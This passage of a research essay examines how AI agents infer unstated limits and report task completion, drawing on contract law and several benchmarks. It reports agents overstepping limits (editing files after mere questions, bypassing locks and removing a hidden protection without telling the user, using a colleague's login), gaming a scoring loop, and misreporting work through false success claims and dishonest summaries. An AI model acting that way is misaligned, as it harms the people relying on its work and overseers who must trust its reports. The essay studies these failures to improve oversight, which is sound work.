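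Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this to a runaway optimiser, but they also suggest that the models may have been copying the pattern of their own earlier actions. The second explanation seems more likely here. The model gained one point for each unit it added and lost ten for each unit of overshoot. Near the end it was gaining 325 points in a step and losing about 110,000, so an agent that maximised its score would have stopped adding units long before. If the model was copying its earlier actions, a limit in the surrounding software would have worked but a better goal wouldn't have, because the goal already penalised overshoot and the model kept adding units anyway.

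The software around a model can also do the maximising. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a field report, describes a system in which one language model rated codebases from 1 to 5. A second model repeatedly rewrote the first one's instructions, and the loop kept whichever version scored best. In an early prototype, the second model replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder, and the first model then returned prose with no ratings. According to the report, "every component behaved as specified." The loop selected for high scores, so neither model had to be a maximiser. The report recommends fixed mechanical checks that no model can overrule, and that can reject work a model has approved.

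This evidence supports designing rewards and loops as if agents could behave like the broom, though it doesn't show that today's agents do. Developers choose what to reward and when a loop ends, so they can penalise wasted steps or accept an honest report of failure without first settling whether the model is really an optimiser.

### The help pages

Suppose a developer trains the help-pages agent with a score of 1 for each correct page and 0 for any other outcome. For the two pages without facts, the agent might earn a point by guessing but can't earn one by honestly reporting that the facts are missing. It therefore gains by guessing, and gains more if it first reads colleagues' private messages to improve its guess.

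A better score might give 1 for a correct page, 0.8 for a page that the agent researched properly and reported as unresolved, and −5 for a page with wrong information. If the chance that a page is right is p, publishing it is worth:

p − 5 × (1 − p)

This is more than 0.8 only if p is above about 97%, so the agent would report a doubtful page instead of guessing. It would still correct the 57 pages whose facts it has, as long as the penalty for the extra effort of correcting a page is less than 0.2. A small penalty for each further check would stop it from repeatedly rechecking those pages.

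The company probably can't retrain its agent, but it can likewise instruct the agent to treat a page as finished once it has been properly researched and reported, and to check each page at most once.

An impact penalty would usually favour labelling the withdrawn product over deleting its page. But attainable utility preservation measures what the agent could still achieve, so if the agent can easily restore the page from a backup, the penalty for deleting it may be small, even though customers can't read the page in the meantime. The developer manual needs its own protection, such as a penalty for changing it or a lock on the files. Designers can only protect things they have thought of, so the agent will have to work out the remaining limits from an eight-word instruction and whatever it finds in the company's files.

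## Whether an AI agent can work out limits that nobody stated

Under most of the six views, someone has to supply terms that the instruction leaves out. An agent working to stated terms still has to know what "help pages" covers, and one that relies on implied authority has to judge what its principal would have wanted. Courts settle similar disagreements about contracts, and their tests are a useful starting point because judges have had to work out how sure they should be before adding words to somebody else's agreement.

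### How courts supply a missing term

The English approach goes back to *The Moorcock*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1889. A ship's owners agreed with the operators of a Thames jetty to unload the ship there. At low tide it had to rest on the river bed, and the uneven ground damaged it. The contract didn't mention the river bed, and LawTeacher's *The Moorcock (1889)* (2018) notes that the operators had no control over it. The court still held them liable. Lord Justice Bowen explained that the law gives a deal "such business efficacy" as both sides must have intended, and a jetty is little use to a shipowner if nobody has checked that a ship can safely lie beside it. But the court added only the duty the deal needed, which was to take reasonable care to find out whether the berth was safe. The operators didn't have to guarantee its safety.

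*Shirlaw v Southern Foundries* (1939) added a test that is easier to picture. As Arbel and Hoffman (2026) describe it in *Generative Gap Filling*, we imagine an officious bystander interrupting the negotiations to suggest a term. If both parties would have silenced him with a testy "Oh, of course!", the term is part of the contract. If a bystander asked the company with the help pages whether the agent should delete a page just because it can't correct it, the company would say of course not. If he asked whether the agent should update the developer manual too, the company might need a long discussion to answer.

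The courts later combined these ideas. In *BP Refinery* (1977), an oil company had agreed with an Australian local authority to pay reduced property taxes on its refinery. When the company stopped occupying the site, the authority argued that the deal had always depended on its staying. The Privy Council, whose judgment the High Court of Australia (1977) publishes, refused to imply that term and set out five conditions that an implied term must meet. Here they are for two terms that an agent might read into its instruction:

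| Condition | "Do not delete a page because you cannot correct it" | "You may also update the developer manual" |
|---|---|---|
| It is reasonable and fair | Yes | Probably |
| The deal would not work without it | Yes, since deletion could defeat the purpose of the job | No, the agent can correct the help pages without it |
| It is so obvious that it goes without saying | Yes | No, another team may own the manual |
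| Someone can express it clearly | Yes | Yes |
| It does not contradict a stated term | Yes | Yes, though it stretches "help pages" |

The second term fails because being reasonable isn't enough. The UK Supreme Court's *Marks and Spencer plc v BNP Paribas Services Trust Company (Jersey) Limited* (2015) shows how strictly judges apply this rule. Marks & Spencer (M&S) rented several floors of a London building. Its lease allowed it to leave early, on 24 January 2012, if it gave notice, owed no rent and paid £919,800 plus tax. Rent was due quarterly in advance, so in December M&S paid for the period up to 24 March. It then paid the exit sum, left in January and asked for a refund of the rent for the last two months. The lease had no term about such a refund.

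M&S had a decent argument from fairness. If it had paid the exit sum before Christmas, everyone would have known that the lease was about to end, and M&S said that it would then have owed only part of the quarter's rent. It argued that it shouldn't owe more because it paid a few weeks later. The court unanimously ruled against it. Lord Neuberger held that an unstated term must be necessary for business purposes or so obvious that it goes without saying. It isn't enough that the term seems fair, or that the parties would have agreed to it if somebody had suggested it. The result was odd, but the lease was workable without the term. The law had also long treated rent paid in advance as non-refundable, and a court shouldn't assume that a full, professionally drafted lease silently provided otherwise.

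Necessity still involves judgment. In *Marks and Spencer*, Neuberger suggested asking whether the contract would lack "commercial or practical coherence" without the term. He also addressed Lord Hoffmann's looser approach from a 2009 case, which was to ask what a reasonable reader would take the contract to mean. Ashfords' *Supreme Court restates the law on implied terms* explains that this approach is acceptable only if the reader, looking at the contract when the parties made it, would find the term obvious or necessary. *Belize It or Not*, an academic commentary, calls the changes "retrogressive steps".

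American law is more willing to fill essential gaps. Under section 204 of the Restatement, when the parties have omitted a term needed to determine their rights, a court supplies one that is "reasonable in the circumstances." But American judges can also be strict. For example, the Delaware court refused to add another regulatory route to Johnson & Johnson's first milestone.

An AI agent shouldn't simply copy the English test. Lawyers who leave a refund clause out of a long lease may well have meant to, but someone who types an eight-word request without mentioning deletion probably wasn't thinking about deletion.

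Mistakes also have different consequences, because a court that refuses to imply a term leaves the contract as the parties signed it, while an agent that decides a limit isn't necessary enough to imply deletes the page. It makes more sense for an agent to apply the strict test to permissions and a looser one to limits. It should edit the manual only if the job can't be done otherwise, but it shouldn't delete a page if it reasonably suspects that somebody wants to keep it. Under the looser test, though, an agent that suspects limits everywhere will leave a lot of work undone.

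### Why incomplete contracts usually work

Most contracts have gaps, but few end in court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that this is because law and culture fill the gaps. Their example is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side expects delivery if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten, even though neither exception is in the contract.

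Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the gaps found in contracts also appear whenever someone gives a goal to an AI system. The causes are much the same, and one is that designers don't know how to express some of what they want in a form that a system can learn. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points scored in a boat-racing game, and the boat went round in circles hitting targets without ever finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such errors as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They propose that researchers try to build AI that can fill these gaps the way people fill gaps in a contract, by drawing on the law and customs around it.

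Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply contract theory to AI agents, even though the theory is about people with interests of their own and an agent gets its goal from its designers. They accept that the relationship is cooperative in principle. But the agent pursues the goal as stated, and wherever that differs from what people value, the agent and its designers are effectively opponents. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such a system "weakly strategic", to distinguish it from one that would manipulate people or rewrite its own goal.

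This was a research proposal, written before language models were trained on most of what people have published about law and manners. An agent now seems to need two abilities. It has to know which term people would expect, and it has to follow that term, even when the term gets in the way of its task. An agent could have the first without the second.

### How well models predict hidden terms

The law professors Arbel and Hoffman tested the first ability. Guesses about a missing contract term are normally hard to grade because nobody knows the right answer, so the two took real contracts, hid a clause that the parties had agreed on, and asked readers to predict it.

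One of the contracts was between a talent agency and a rapper who was to perform for $40,000. The hidden clause let the agency keep its commission if the show didn't happen for any reason except the agency's gross negligence. Participants saw the rest of the contract, learned that the rapper had cancelled after a fall, and chose among four answers about the commission. The other two contracts dealt with a law firm's fee and a bottle manufacturer's unsold stock. The participants were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six language models, each run 20 times.

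| Who answered, and what they saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Members of the public, contract with the clause hidden | 55% |
| Lawyers and judges, contract with the clause hidden | 59% |
| Models, contract with the clause hidden | 88% |
| Models, only the title of the contract | 68% |
| Models, contract rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |

The models did far better than the lawyers, but the last two rows show that much of their success came from prior knowledge of typical deals. On the law firm's fee and the bottles, they did just as well without the contract as with it. On the rapper's agreement, which was less typical, they did barely better than chance without the contract. When the researchers reversed a contract's direction, the models did not change their predictions enough.

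A second test on 119 recent commercial contracts gave a similar overall result, 87%. Arbel and Hoffman had a model sort the hidden clauses by whether they followed the usual legal or market rule. The models recovered 93.6% of the clauses that followed it and 59.8% of those that didn't. All six models missed the same five clauses, each of which reversed a usual rule. One let a company sublicense its rights to anybody without asking. So a second model may not catch the first one's mistake, since both are likely to predict the usual term.

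The models were also worse at the details of a term than at its general direction. A follow-up question asked about the details, such as what would make the agency lose its commission. The models got both the first question and the follow-up right 54% of the time, compared with about 26% for people. On the bottle contract, 84 runs answered the first question correctly, but none of them got the price right. An agent could similarly know that there is a limit on whom it may email and still be wrong about whom the limit excludes.

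These results probably overstate how well an agent would fill gaps in its own instructions. Arbel and Hoffman told readers where the gap was, whereas an agent has to notice that "bring up to date" doesn't cover withdrawn products. Their readers also had a whole contract to learn from. An eight-word instruction gives an agent little more information than a title, so the 68% result may be the closer comparison, although an agent can also learn from the company's files.

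The experiment also covers only terms that the parties had settled. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that when parties leave something out because they disagree about it, there is no shared intention that a reader could recover. If the sales team wants the page on the withdrawn product removed and the repair team wants it kept, the agent can't work out what "the company" wants by reading carefully, and somebody has to decide whether the page stays.

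### What agents do when the scope is missing

An AI agent is overeager when it does something its principal didn't authorise during an ordinary, harmless task. Qu and colleagues, who ran the test in which agents deleted the only copy of a system's passwords, built a benchmark called Overeager-Bench to measure this behaviour. They count an action as overeager if the user hasn't authorised it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads a file from a list of sensitive ones.

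Overeager-Bench has 500 tasks of 24 types, and the researchers collected about 7,500 runs. Each task contains traps, such as a file that looks like rubbish but isn't. The researchers checked each task against scripts for a cautious, a moderate and an overeager agent. They accepted it only if an agent could finish it without setting off a trap and the overeager script set off more traps than the cautious one.

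They first wrote the authorised scope into each task and found that agents rarely overstepped. To see how much this mattered, they took 76 tasks and removed only the block of text headed "Scope of consent". They ran both versions in Claude Code with three different models:

| Model running in Claude Code | Runs that overstepped, scope stated (of 76) | Runs that overstepped, scope removed (of 76) |
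|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0 (0.0%) | 13 (17.1%) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 (3.9%) | 16 (21.1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 (3.9%) | 12 (15.8%) |

Because nothing else changed, this is good evidence that stating the scope prevented some of the violations. Without the statement, agents still stayed within bounds in roughly five runs out of six. They can infer limits, but not reliably enough for a task that could destroy the only copy of something.

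The size of the effect is much less certain. When Qu and colleagues also varied the wording, files and other features of the tasks, removing the stated scope raised GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points. They treat the results from the 76 tasks as an upper bound because they picked those tasks by hand and the tasks were especially sensitive to the change. Results on those tasks also varied between rounds. MiniMax-M2.7's rate without a stated scope was 21.1% in one round and 6.6% in another.

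Across the full benchmark, how often an agent overstepped depended more on the software around the model than on the model itself. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped far less often than Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Asking first doesn't seem to have lowered its completion rate much. OpenHands completed 74.8% of the tasks and the others between 69.9% and 73.5%, though its figures leave out runs that timed out.

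An automatic scorer graded the runs. A person who rechecked 50 of them found that it had caught every real violation, but that 24% of the violations it flagged were false, all of them in one type of task. A larger problem is that the benchmark can only test limits the researchers could list beforehand, and the limits that cause the most trouble in open-ended work are the ones nobody listed.

### The same model in a different test

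If the software around the model decides how often an agent oversteps, OpenHands looks like the safe choice. But Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SNARE*, tested the same four products again and got a very different result for OpenHands. Agents overstepped in 19.51% of 10,000 runs, and OpenHands was the worst of the four, with an average of 36%. The contrast is clearest for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which appeared in both tests:

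| Product running Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Overeager-Bench | SNARE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

Overeager-Bench counted only the traps in its tasks. SNARE also counted a run as overeager if the agent added or removed any file that the task hadn't called for, even if the user wouldn't have minded. An agent that leaves a page of working notes in the folder would fail SNARE but could pass Overeager-Bench. If OpenHands tends to leave such files behind, that alone could account for much of its rise.

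SNARE was also designed to provoke overstepping. For each pairing of a product with a model, the software ran every type of task at least 15 times, which used 360 of the 500 runs. It steered the other 140 towards the types of task in which that pairing had overstepped most. It also put one or two nudges towards overstepping in each task's prompt or files. Qu and colleagues therefore describe SNARE's results as elicitation rates, which show how often the test could provoke overstepping, and warn against reading them as rates for everyday work.

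Some of SNARE's tasks leave room for argument about what the user authorised. In one, the user asks the agent to move an old database to a new format and reuse the existing configuration. All four products opened a settings file and copied live passwords from it into a new file, where others could read them. Copying the passwords was clearly careless, because the agent could have referred to them by name. But SNARE also treats opening the settings file as out of scope, although a user who asks an agent to reuse the existing configuration has little reason to object to the agent reading it.

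In both tests, the product made a large difference. In SNARE, it accounted for 56% of the variation in rates, compared with 21% for the model and 23% for particular combinations of the two. The safest product differed between the tests, so a company shouldn't choose a product based on either ranking.

### Questions treated as instructions

In artificial tasks, a model may also realise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tried to avoid this by starting from real work. They took 100 public records of people working with Claude Code, cut each one partway through and had another model write the user's next messages and the output of the agent's tools, steering the conversation towards one of three situations. Testing three models this way produced 900 audits, in which judges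 scored only what the agent did after the cut.

The method seems to have worked. A judge compared the continued sessions from a sample of 90 audits with other real sessions, and picked the continuation as more realistic 42% of the time. It picked the original sessions 43% of the time, and scenarios that a model invented from scratch 29% of the time. In five of the 900 audits the agent wondered whether the situation was real, but it never concluded outright that it was being tested.

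In the first situation, the user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow, so the right response was to answer. Kimi K3 edited, created or deleted files in 31% of these audits, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15% and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6%. Kimi considered that the user might want only an answer. In one case it reasoned, "This is a question, but it might be inviting a solution", and edited the file after reasoning at length about the design. When a user asked DeepSeek how feasible a change would be, it replied that it had already made the change.

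Some of these edits were harmless. A person who checked ten of the audits disagreed with the judge on three, because the agent had changed only comments or documents. If only changes to how the program works counted, perhaps 55% of the flagged cases would remain, though ten audits are too few for a precise figure. But edits to documents should count for the help pages, because there the documents are the product. If the head of support asks, "Why does this page still mention the old fee?", the agent shouldn't publish a new page in reply.

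In the second situation, the agent's own login failed while a colleague's working login was available. Agents used the colleague's login in 1% to 6% of audits. In some audits the agent never came across that login, so the figure doesn't show how often agents that find it leave it unused.

In the third situation, the agent had to edit a locked file to finish its task. All three models got around the lock in 87% to 94% of audits, by unlocking the file, copying it or moving its contents elsewhere. A lock doesn't always mean that editing is forbidden, because files sometimes become read-only by accident, and a human programmer might unlock one without hesitating. But in one audit GPT-5.6 Terra failed to unlock the file, found that somebody had also marked it as unchangeable, recognised this as a separate protection, removed it, and never told the user. Even if it was fair to guess at first that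 the lock was accidental, the model should have abandoned that guess when it found the second protection.

Lim and Neo then repeated the test with a written rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing either. Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13% of audits. In one audit, it noted that the file was off limits and then wrote, "I need to work around it." Ambiguity therefore explains most of the original violations but not all, and for some models, software has to enforce the written rule.

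The audits have limitations. The models that played the user and did all the judging came from the same company as DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agents also continued sessions that a different model had begun and worked with simulated tools, so nobody knows how closely they would repeat this behaviour in a real project.

### Why the rates differ so much

Agents overstepped in 0.2% to 94% of runs, depending on the test. These rates are compatible because each applies to a particular set of situations and a particular definition of overstepping. With the same models, locked files almost always led to a violation, while a colleague's login rarely did. An average over a set of tasks therefore depends as much on which tasks were chosen as on the agents.

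Estimating how often an agent would overstep at a particular company also requires knowing how often each situation comes up there, which none of the three tests measured. Suppose that 1 in 100 requests runs into a locked file and 20 in 100 are questions. Per 100 requests, a model that bypasses 90% of locks and makes unrequested edits after 6% of questions would bypass a lock 0.9 times and make unrequested edits 1.2 times. The unrequested edits would be more common overall, even though the model makes them after only a small share of questions.

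The comparisons within each test are more useful than the overall rates. The paired tasks in Overeager-Bench show the effect of removing one block of text, and Lim and Neo's test shows the effect of adding a written rule. SNARE is good at finding ways an agent can fail, which developers need before release. The audits are the best guide to how an agent behaves when the work looks real.

### Stating, inferring or asking

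The evidence supports stating any limit that somebody can think of. Doing so takes only a sentence, and it sharply reduced violations in both experiments that tested it, though important limits should also be built into the software. This evidence also favors the view that a task is finished when its stated terms are met.

Nobody can state every limit, and Arbel and Hoffman's results suggest that an agent is least likely to guess the unusual ones. A company doesn't need to tell its agent that prices on the help pages should be correct, but if it keeps pages on withdrawn products for ten years because customers still repair those products, and most companies would take the pages down, it needs to say so. People tend to write out the obvious rules instead, because their own unusual habits seem normal to them.

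An agent can reasonably rely on inference for small steps that it can undo, provided its guesses are reliable enough. In the earlier calculation, an agent that was 95% sure its principal wanted an edit could make it without asking, because undoing it would cost only $10. If such guesses were right only 60% of the time, a $2 question would save an expected $3.20, so the agent should ask first.

An agent doesn't know whether its company is typical. It can look for signs, such as a locked file, or a page that looks obsolete but that somebody edited last week. These are reasons to ask, but the audits suggest that agents currently treat at least locked files as obstacles to clear. An agent should also ask when its files show that people disagree, because there is no settled answer to infer.

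### An experiment that would decide

The existing studies don't show whether an agent that knows a limit will respect it. Arbel and Hoffman's models predicted terms but didn't have to act on them, and the other tests had agents act without first asking what they thought the limits were. An agent that unlocks a file may have misunderstood what its principal wanted, or understood and unlocked it anyway. An agent that misunderstood needs more information, while one that ignored a limit it understood needs different training or a lock it can't open.

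A better experiment would combine the two methods. Researchers could collect real tasks whose principals had written down limits, hide one limit from each task and let agents do the work with real tools in an isolated copy of the project. They would assign the tasks at random to four groups:

- The agent sees the limit.
- The limit is hidden.
- The limit is hidden, but the agent can put questions to the person who wrote it.
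- The limit is hidden, and the agent must predict any unstated limits before it starts.

The people who wrote the limits would judge the results, without knowing which group a run came from. They would count unnecessary questions and unfinished work as well as violations, because an agent that does nothing would violate no limits. Half of the hidden limits should be conventional and half unusual, and each model should run in at least two products.

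If agents in the fourth group predicted the limits correctly and broke them anyway, making agents better at inferring limits wouldn't help much. If the fourth group mostly failed to predict the unusual limits but the third group asked about them, companies could rely on agents to ask about limits that the companies forgot to state. If agents neither predicted the limits nor asked about them, someone would have to write the limits down, and open-ended instructions would suit only work that the company can undo.

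The experiment would need about 100 tasks per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in violations from 17% to 5%. If the true effect is closer to the 2.6 points that Overeager-Bench found under more varied conditions, it would need about 2,400 per group.

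## Whether an AI agent's report that it has finished can be believed

An agent that stays within its limits can still be wrong about whether it has finished. Most of the six views rely on the agent's own account at some point. The effort view depends on an honest record of failed searches, substantial performance requires the agent to disclose what is missing, and a principal who approves work usually reads the agent's summary first. Most frameworks that Wang and colleagues surveyed go further and let a signal from the model end the run.

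A false report can have three causes. The agent may not know the state of the work, for example because it never checked that its edit to a page went live. It may know that two pages are still wrong but report them as correct. Or it may know what it has done but misunderstand what "done" means, and count a page as finished once it has emailed a colleague about it. "Know" here means only that the information is in the agent's record and that the agent can state it when asked. All three causes can produce the report "All 60 pages are up to date", but they need different remedies.

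### Claims of success after a failure

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 recorded runs by eight families of models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. A program checks the final state of each task, so a refund counts only if it is in the database. Advani divided the agents' 1,730 failures into those where the agent's closing message claimed success ("your refund has been processed") and those where the agent admitted a problem.

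Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but only 3% of failed telecom tasks. Advani suggests this is because the simulated telecom customer can check whether the fix worked. That is plausible, but telecom was the only one of the three domains where the customer could do this, and telecom tasks differ in other ways too. The rates also varied between models, from 13% to 79% of failures.

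These are shares of failures. False claims of success made up about 6% of all the runs, because the agents usually succeeded.

Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeActionBench*, measured the same thing without having to interpret anybody's wording. They had models write code to control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, such as stacking objects, with three attempts at each. To stop, the model calls a "done" tool and states whether it succeeded. A hidden program then checks where the objects ended up and never tells the model the result. The three strongest systems did this when they failed:

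| | GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's own software | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts (of 75) | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| Admitted failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Claimed success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Made no claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |

The attempts without a claim all ended because the model ran out of time or tool calls, so they aren't false reports. Among the failed attempts where the model did report success or failure, Astra wrongly claimed success in 3 of 17 and the two Opus systems in 24 of 50. In 126 successful attempts, the three systems wrongly reported failure only twice.

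A principal sees only the claim and has to decide whether to believe it. Astra was right in 54 of its 57 claims of success (95%), and the Opus systems were right in 66 of 90 (73%). Part of Astra's advantage is that it failed less often, so it had fewer failures to misreport.

### Reports while the work is under way

Wang and colleagues told each model to report its status throughout the telecom tasks from τ²-bench by ending every message to the customer with one of four tags. The tags mean that the agent still needs information, is ready to act, has changed something but not finished the task, or has nothing left to do.

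To find the correct tag, a program replays the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the simulated phone system and reads the resulting state. If the customer's phone has two faults and the agent has fixed one, the correct tag is "changed but unfinished". The program assigns this tag before anyone looks at the model's tag. The phone's state can't show whether the agent still needs information or is ready to act, so either tag counts as correct before the first change. Twenty of the 114 tasks should end with a transfer to a human, and these count as complete only after the agent makes the transfer.

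Eleven models attempted the full set. Four mostly ignored the instruction and tagged at most 10.1% of their messages. The other seven tagged at least 93.2%, with these results:

| Model | Correct before acting | Correct midway | Correct when finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.5% | about 16% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
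| Grok 4.6 | 96.4% | about 54% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra leave out the penalty for a formatting fault. Astra wrapped every reply in a data format that the scoring program rejected, so it scored zero throughout under the strict rules. Astra had the best midway record, but software that reads tags literally could not have used any of its replies.

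GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were almost always wrong midway, but they mostly understated their progress, which is less dangerous than claiming completion too early. Among the five models that did worst midway, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags were for a stage the agent had already passed, and only 10% to 18% were for completion. An agent can also succeed despite wrong tags. In one run, GPT-5.5 solved the customer's problem even though both of its midway tags indicated that it hadn't changed anything yet.

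The newer models have the opposite weakness, which is mistaking finished tasks for unfinished ones. Astra was right every time midway through a task but recognised completion only about half the time. Claude Opus 5, which ran on 106 of the tasks, scored 94.7% midway and 63.6% at the end. When Astra, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were wrong about a finished task, they always named an earlier stage.

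Astra's 135 messages after completion suggest why. It never used the "completed" tag in the 18 that followed a transfer to a human, or in the 42 sent before the customer had said that the problem was solved. It used the tag in 65 of the other 75. Wang and colleagues found the customers' confirmations by searching for keywords, so the split is rough, and they don't claim that caution caused the errors. But the pattern is consistent with Astra taking "completed" to mean that the problem is solved and the customer has said so. That would be correct if the principal decides when a task is finished, but the benchmark counts the task as complete as soon as the phone works.

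Two other results support this. Opus 5 recognised completion 98.8% of the time in a scripted test with a clear ending, and Astra reported failure after only one of its 55 successes with the robot. The tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but neither model seems generally unable to tell when it has finished.

An agent that doesn't recognize it has finished can do damage by continuing to act. For *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave eight blind people an agent that operates desktop applications and collected 1,258 of their commands over three weeks. They then reran the commands with four other models. The five models left 2,148 commands partly completed, and in 410 of these (19.1%) the agent failed to stop at the right point. In one case, the agent created the new Excel sheet the user had asked for, didn't signal that it was done, and kept creating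 more sheets.

That 19.1% also includes agents that stopped too early or kept repeating a useless step, so it isn't a rate of false reports. The models are also older, and the best of them was GPT-5. The study does describe a different kind of false report, in which an agent asked to set custom margins in Word told the user that Word had no such option, when it did. People who use screen readers may find such a claim slow to check. A company that accepts "I searched and it can't be done" as a valid way to finish has to check some of those reports too.

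### StageIF

In the telecom test, the researchers could score only the messages that an agent happened to send. Wang and colleagues therefore built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted storylines about scheduling and customer support. The script controls everything before the report, including the agent's own earlier turns, so every model faces the same situation. The researchers decide the correct answer beforehand.

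Suppose a user asks an agent to move a meeting to Friday and then notify the participants. The script stops just after the meeting has moved. The agent should then send a message saying that it will notify the participants next, with a tag for unfinished work. It can fail by omitting the tag, writing it in the wrong format, naming the wrong stage, or sending the notifications without reporting first.

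Six of the seven models in the main test scored 29 to 89 percentage points lower while work remained than at the end. The most extreme, Qwen3.5-35B, reported correctly 98% of the time when the task was finished and 3% of the time after the first step. In most of these failures, the model left out the tag or called a tool when it should have reported. Models named the wrong stage in 13.6% of cases after the first step and in under 2% at the other points.

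The failures in StageIF look different from those in the telecom test largely because the two tests count different things. The telecom test scores messages to the customer, so an agent that calls a tool and says nothing can't fail there. The analysis of wrong tags also left out the four models that rarely used tags. StageIF fixes the points at which the agent must speak, so acting instead of speaking at those points counts against the agent.

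StageIF's low scores are therefore less alarming than they look. An agent that notifies the participants without announcing it first has done something useful, and two of the models often acted at these points even when nobody had asked them for reports. StageIF shows that agents often don't report their progress when asked, which matters for software that waits for a report, but it is weaker evidence that they are mistaken about their progress.

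### When the agent doesn't know the state of the work

In one version of StageIF, the prompt stated which stage the task had reached, so the model didn't have to work it out. For the six models with a clear gap between unfinished and finished work, this narrowed the gap by at most a sixth, so ignorance of the stage can't explain most of those failures. Ignorance is a more likely explanation in the robot tasks, where a model has to judge from camera images whether an object is in the right place.

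An agent that wrongly reports success out of ignorance needs better evidence about the work itself. The help-pages agent should reopen each page after publishing it and compare the text with the product database. Better still, an ordinary program can make the comparison, as in Liu's Evidence-Carrying Termination.

Asking the agent whether it is sure is much less useful. Wang and colleagues directly questioned models that had wrongly reported an unfinished task as completed, and the models repeated the error in all 820 cases. Deleting the earlier wrong tag from the record barely helped. A direct question works much better when the agent has left out its report. In a separate set of 2,654 requests, the models named the correct stage 98% of the time, although the agent was waiting for information in all of them, which may be an easy stage to recognise.

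Having another model read the record isn't a reliable substitute for checking the work either. Advani tested five models as judges, scoring them by how often they rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge scored above 0.65 on the customer-service runs, even with the full task specification, because confident closing messages misled them. A simple statistical program based on which words and phrases appear in the record scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. When the same number of runs were sent to human reviewers, such programs caught four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge.

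The simple program can't confirm that a refund exists, and it needs past runs with known outcomes to learn from. It works best for choosing which reports people should check first.

Software that tracks the state of the task for itself can also decide when to stop. Wang and colleagues compared several stopping rules on their 12 scripted storylines with eight models, which this time carried out the tasks:

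| What ends the run | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The model's tag, or a missing tag | 40.8% |
| A reply without a tool call | 53.8% |
| The software's own record of the task | 40.8% |
| The same, with permission to use default values | 81.1% |

When the software found work left to do, it told the agent to continue. This helped only when the message also let the agent use default values for missing details, as the simulated user's messages did under the first two rules. An accurate record of what remains therefore isn't enough if the agent waits for an answer before continuing. Under the first rule, false claims of completion ended only 1.6% of runs, while missing tags ended 22.7%. A company that relies on tags should therefore have its software prompt the agent again when a tag is missing, instead of ending the run.

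### When the agent knows and misreports

It is hard to prove that an agent knew its report was false. One of Anthropic's tests comes fairly close by asking a model to summarize the record of a coding session that contains failures a user could easily miss. The model has the failures in front of it, although it may still overlook them. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed Anthropic's results, reports that on this narrow task Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time and Claude Fable 5 only 4.6%.

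Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task. But it is more likely than other recent Claude models to lie when the company deploying it tells it to and the harm seems small. A support agent instructed to assure every customer that the problem is solved may therefore do so even when it isn't.

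Since the agent already has the facts, more checking of its own work won't help. It needs an approved way to admit failure, like the one that sharply reduced GPT-5's cheating on impossible coding tasks. The company should also keep a log the agent can't edit, so somebody can compare claims like "I tested every link" with the commands the agent ran.

Reading a model's written reasoning might reveal that its report was knowingly false, but an absence of suspicious reasoning is weaker evidence of honesty than it was with earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra does seem better behaved than Sol overall, with about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks.

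### When the agent misreads "done"

A variation on StageIF shows that the meaning of "completed" can easily shift. After the meeting had moved, Wang and colleagues removed the notification tool and told the model that another system would notify the participants. Nobody had notified them yet, so the task was still unfinished, but false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. In a follow-up experiment, each change alone raised the rate.

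The models may have taken "completed" to mean that nothing remained for them to do. An employee who has passed a file to the next department might say "done" in the same sense, and a colleague would probably understand. But a program that closes the customer's request when it receives that word would close it before the next department had finished.

The remedy is to report each fact separately instead of using one word for all of them. The help-pages agent could fill in a short form stating which pages match the product list, which steps remain and who is responsible for them, and whether the head of support has accepted the work. If it has emailed a colleague about the cancellation fee, it can then report that its own part is done without reporting the page as correct. Astra could use the same form in the telecom test to report that the phone works and that the customer hasn't confirmed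 it yet.

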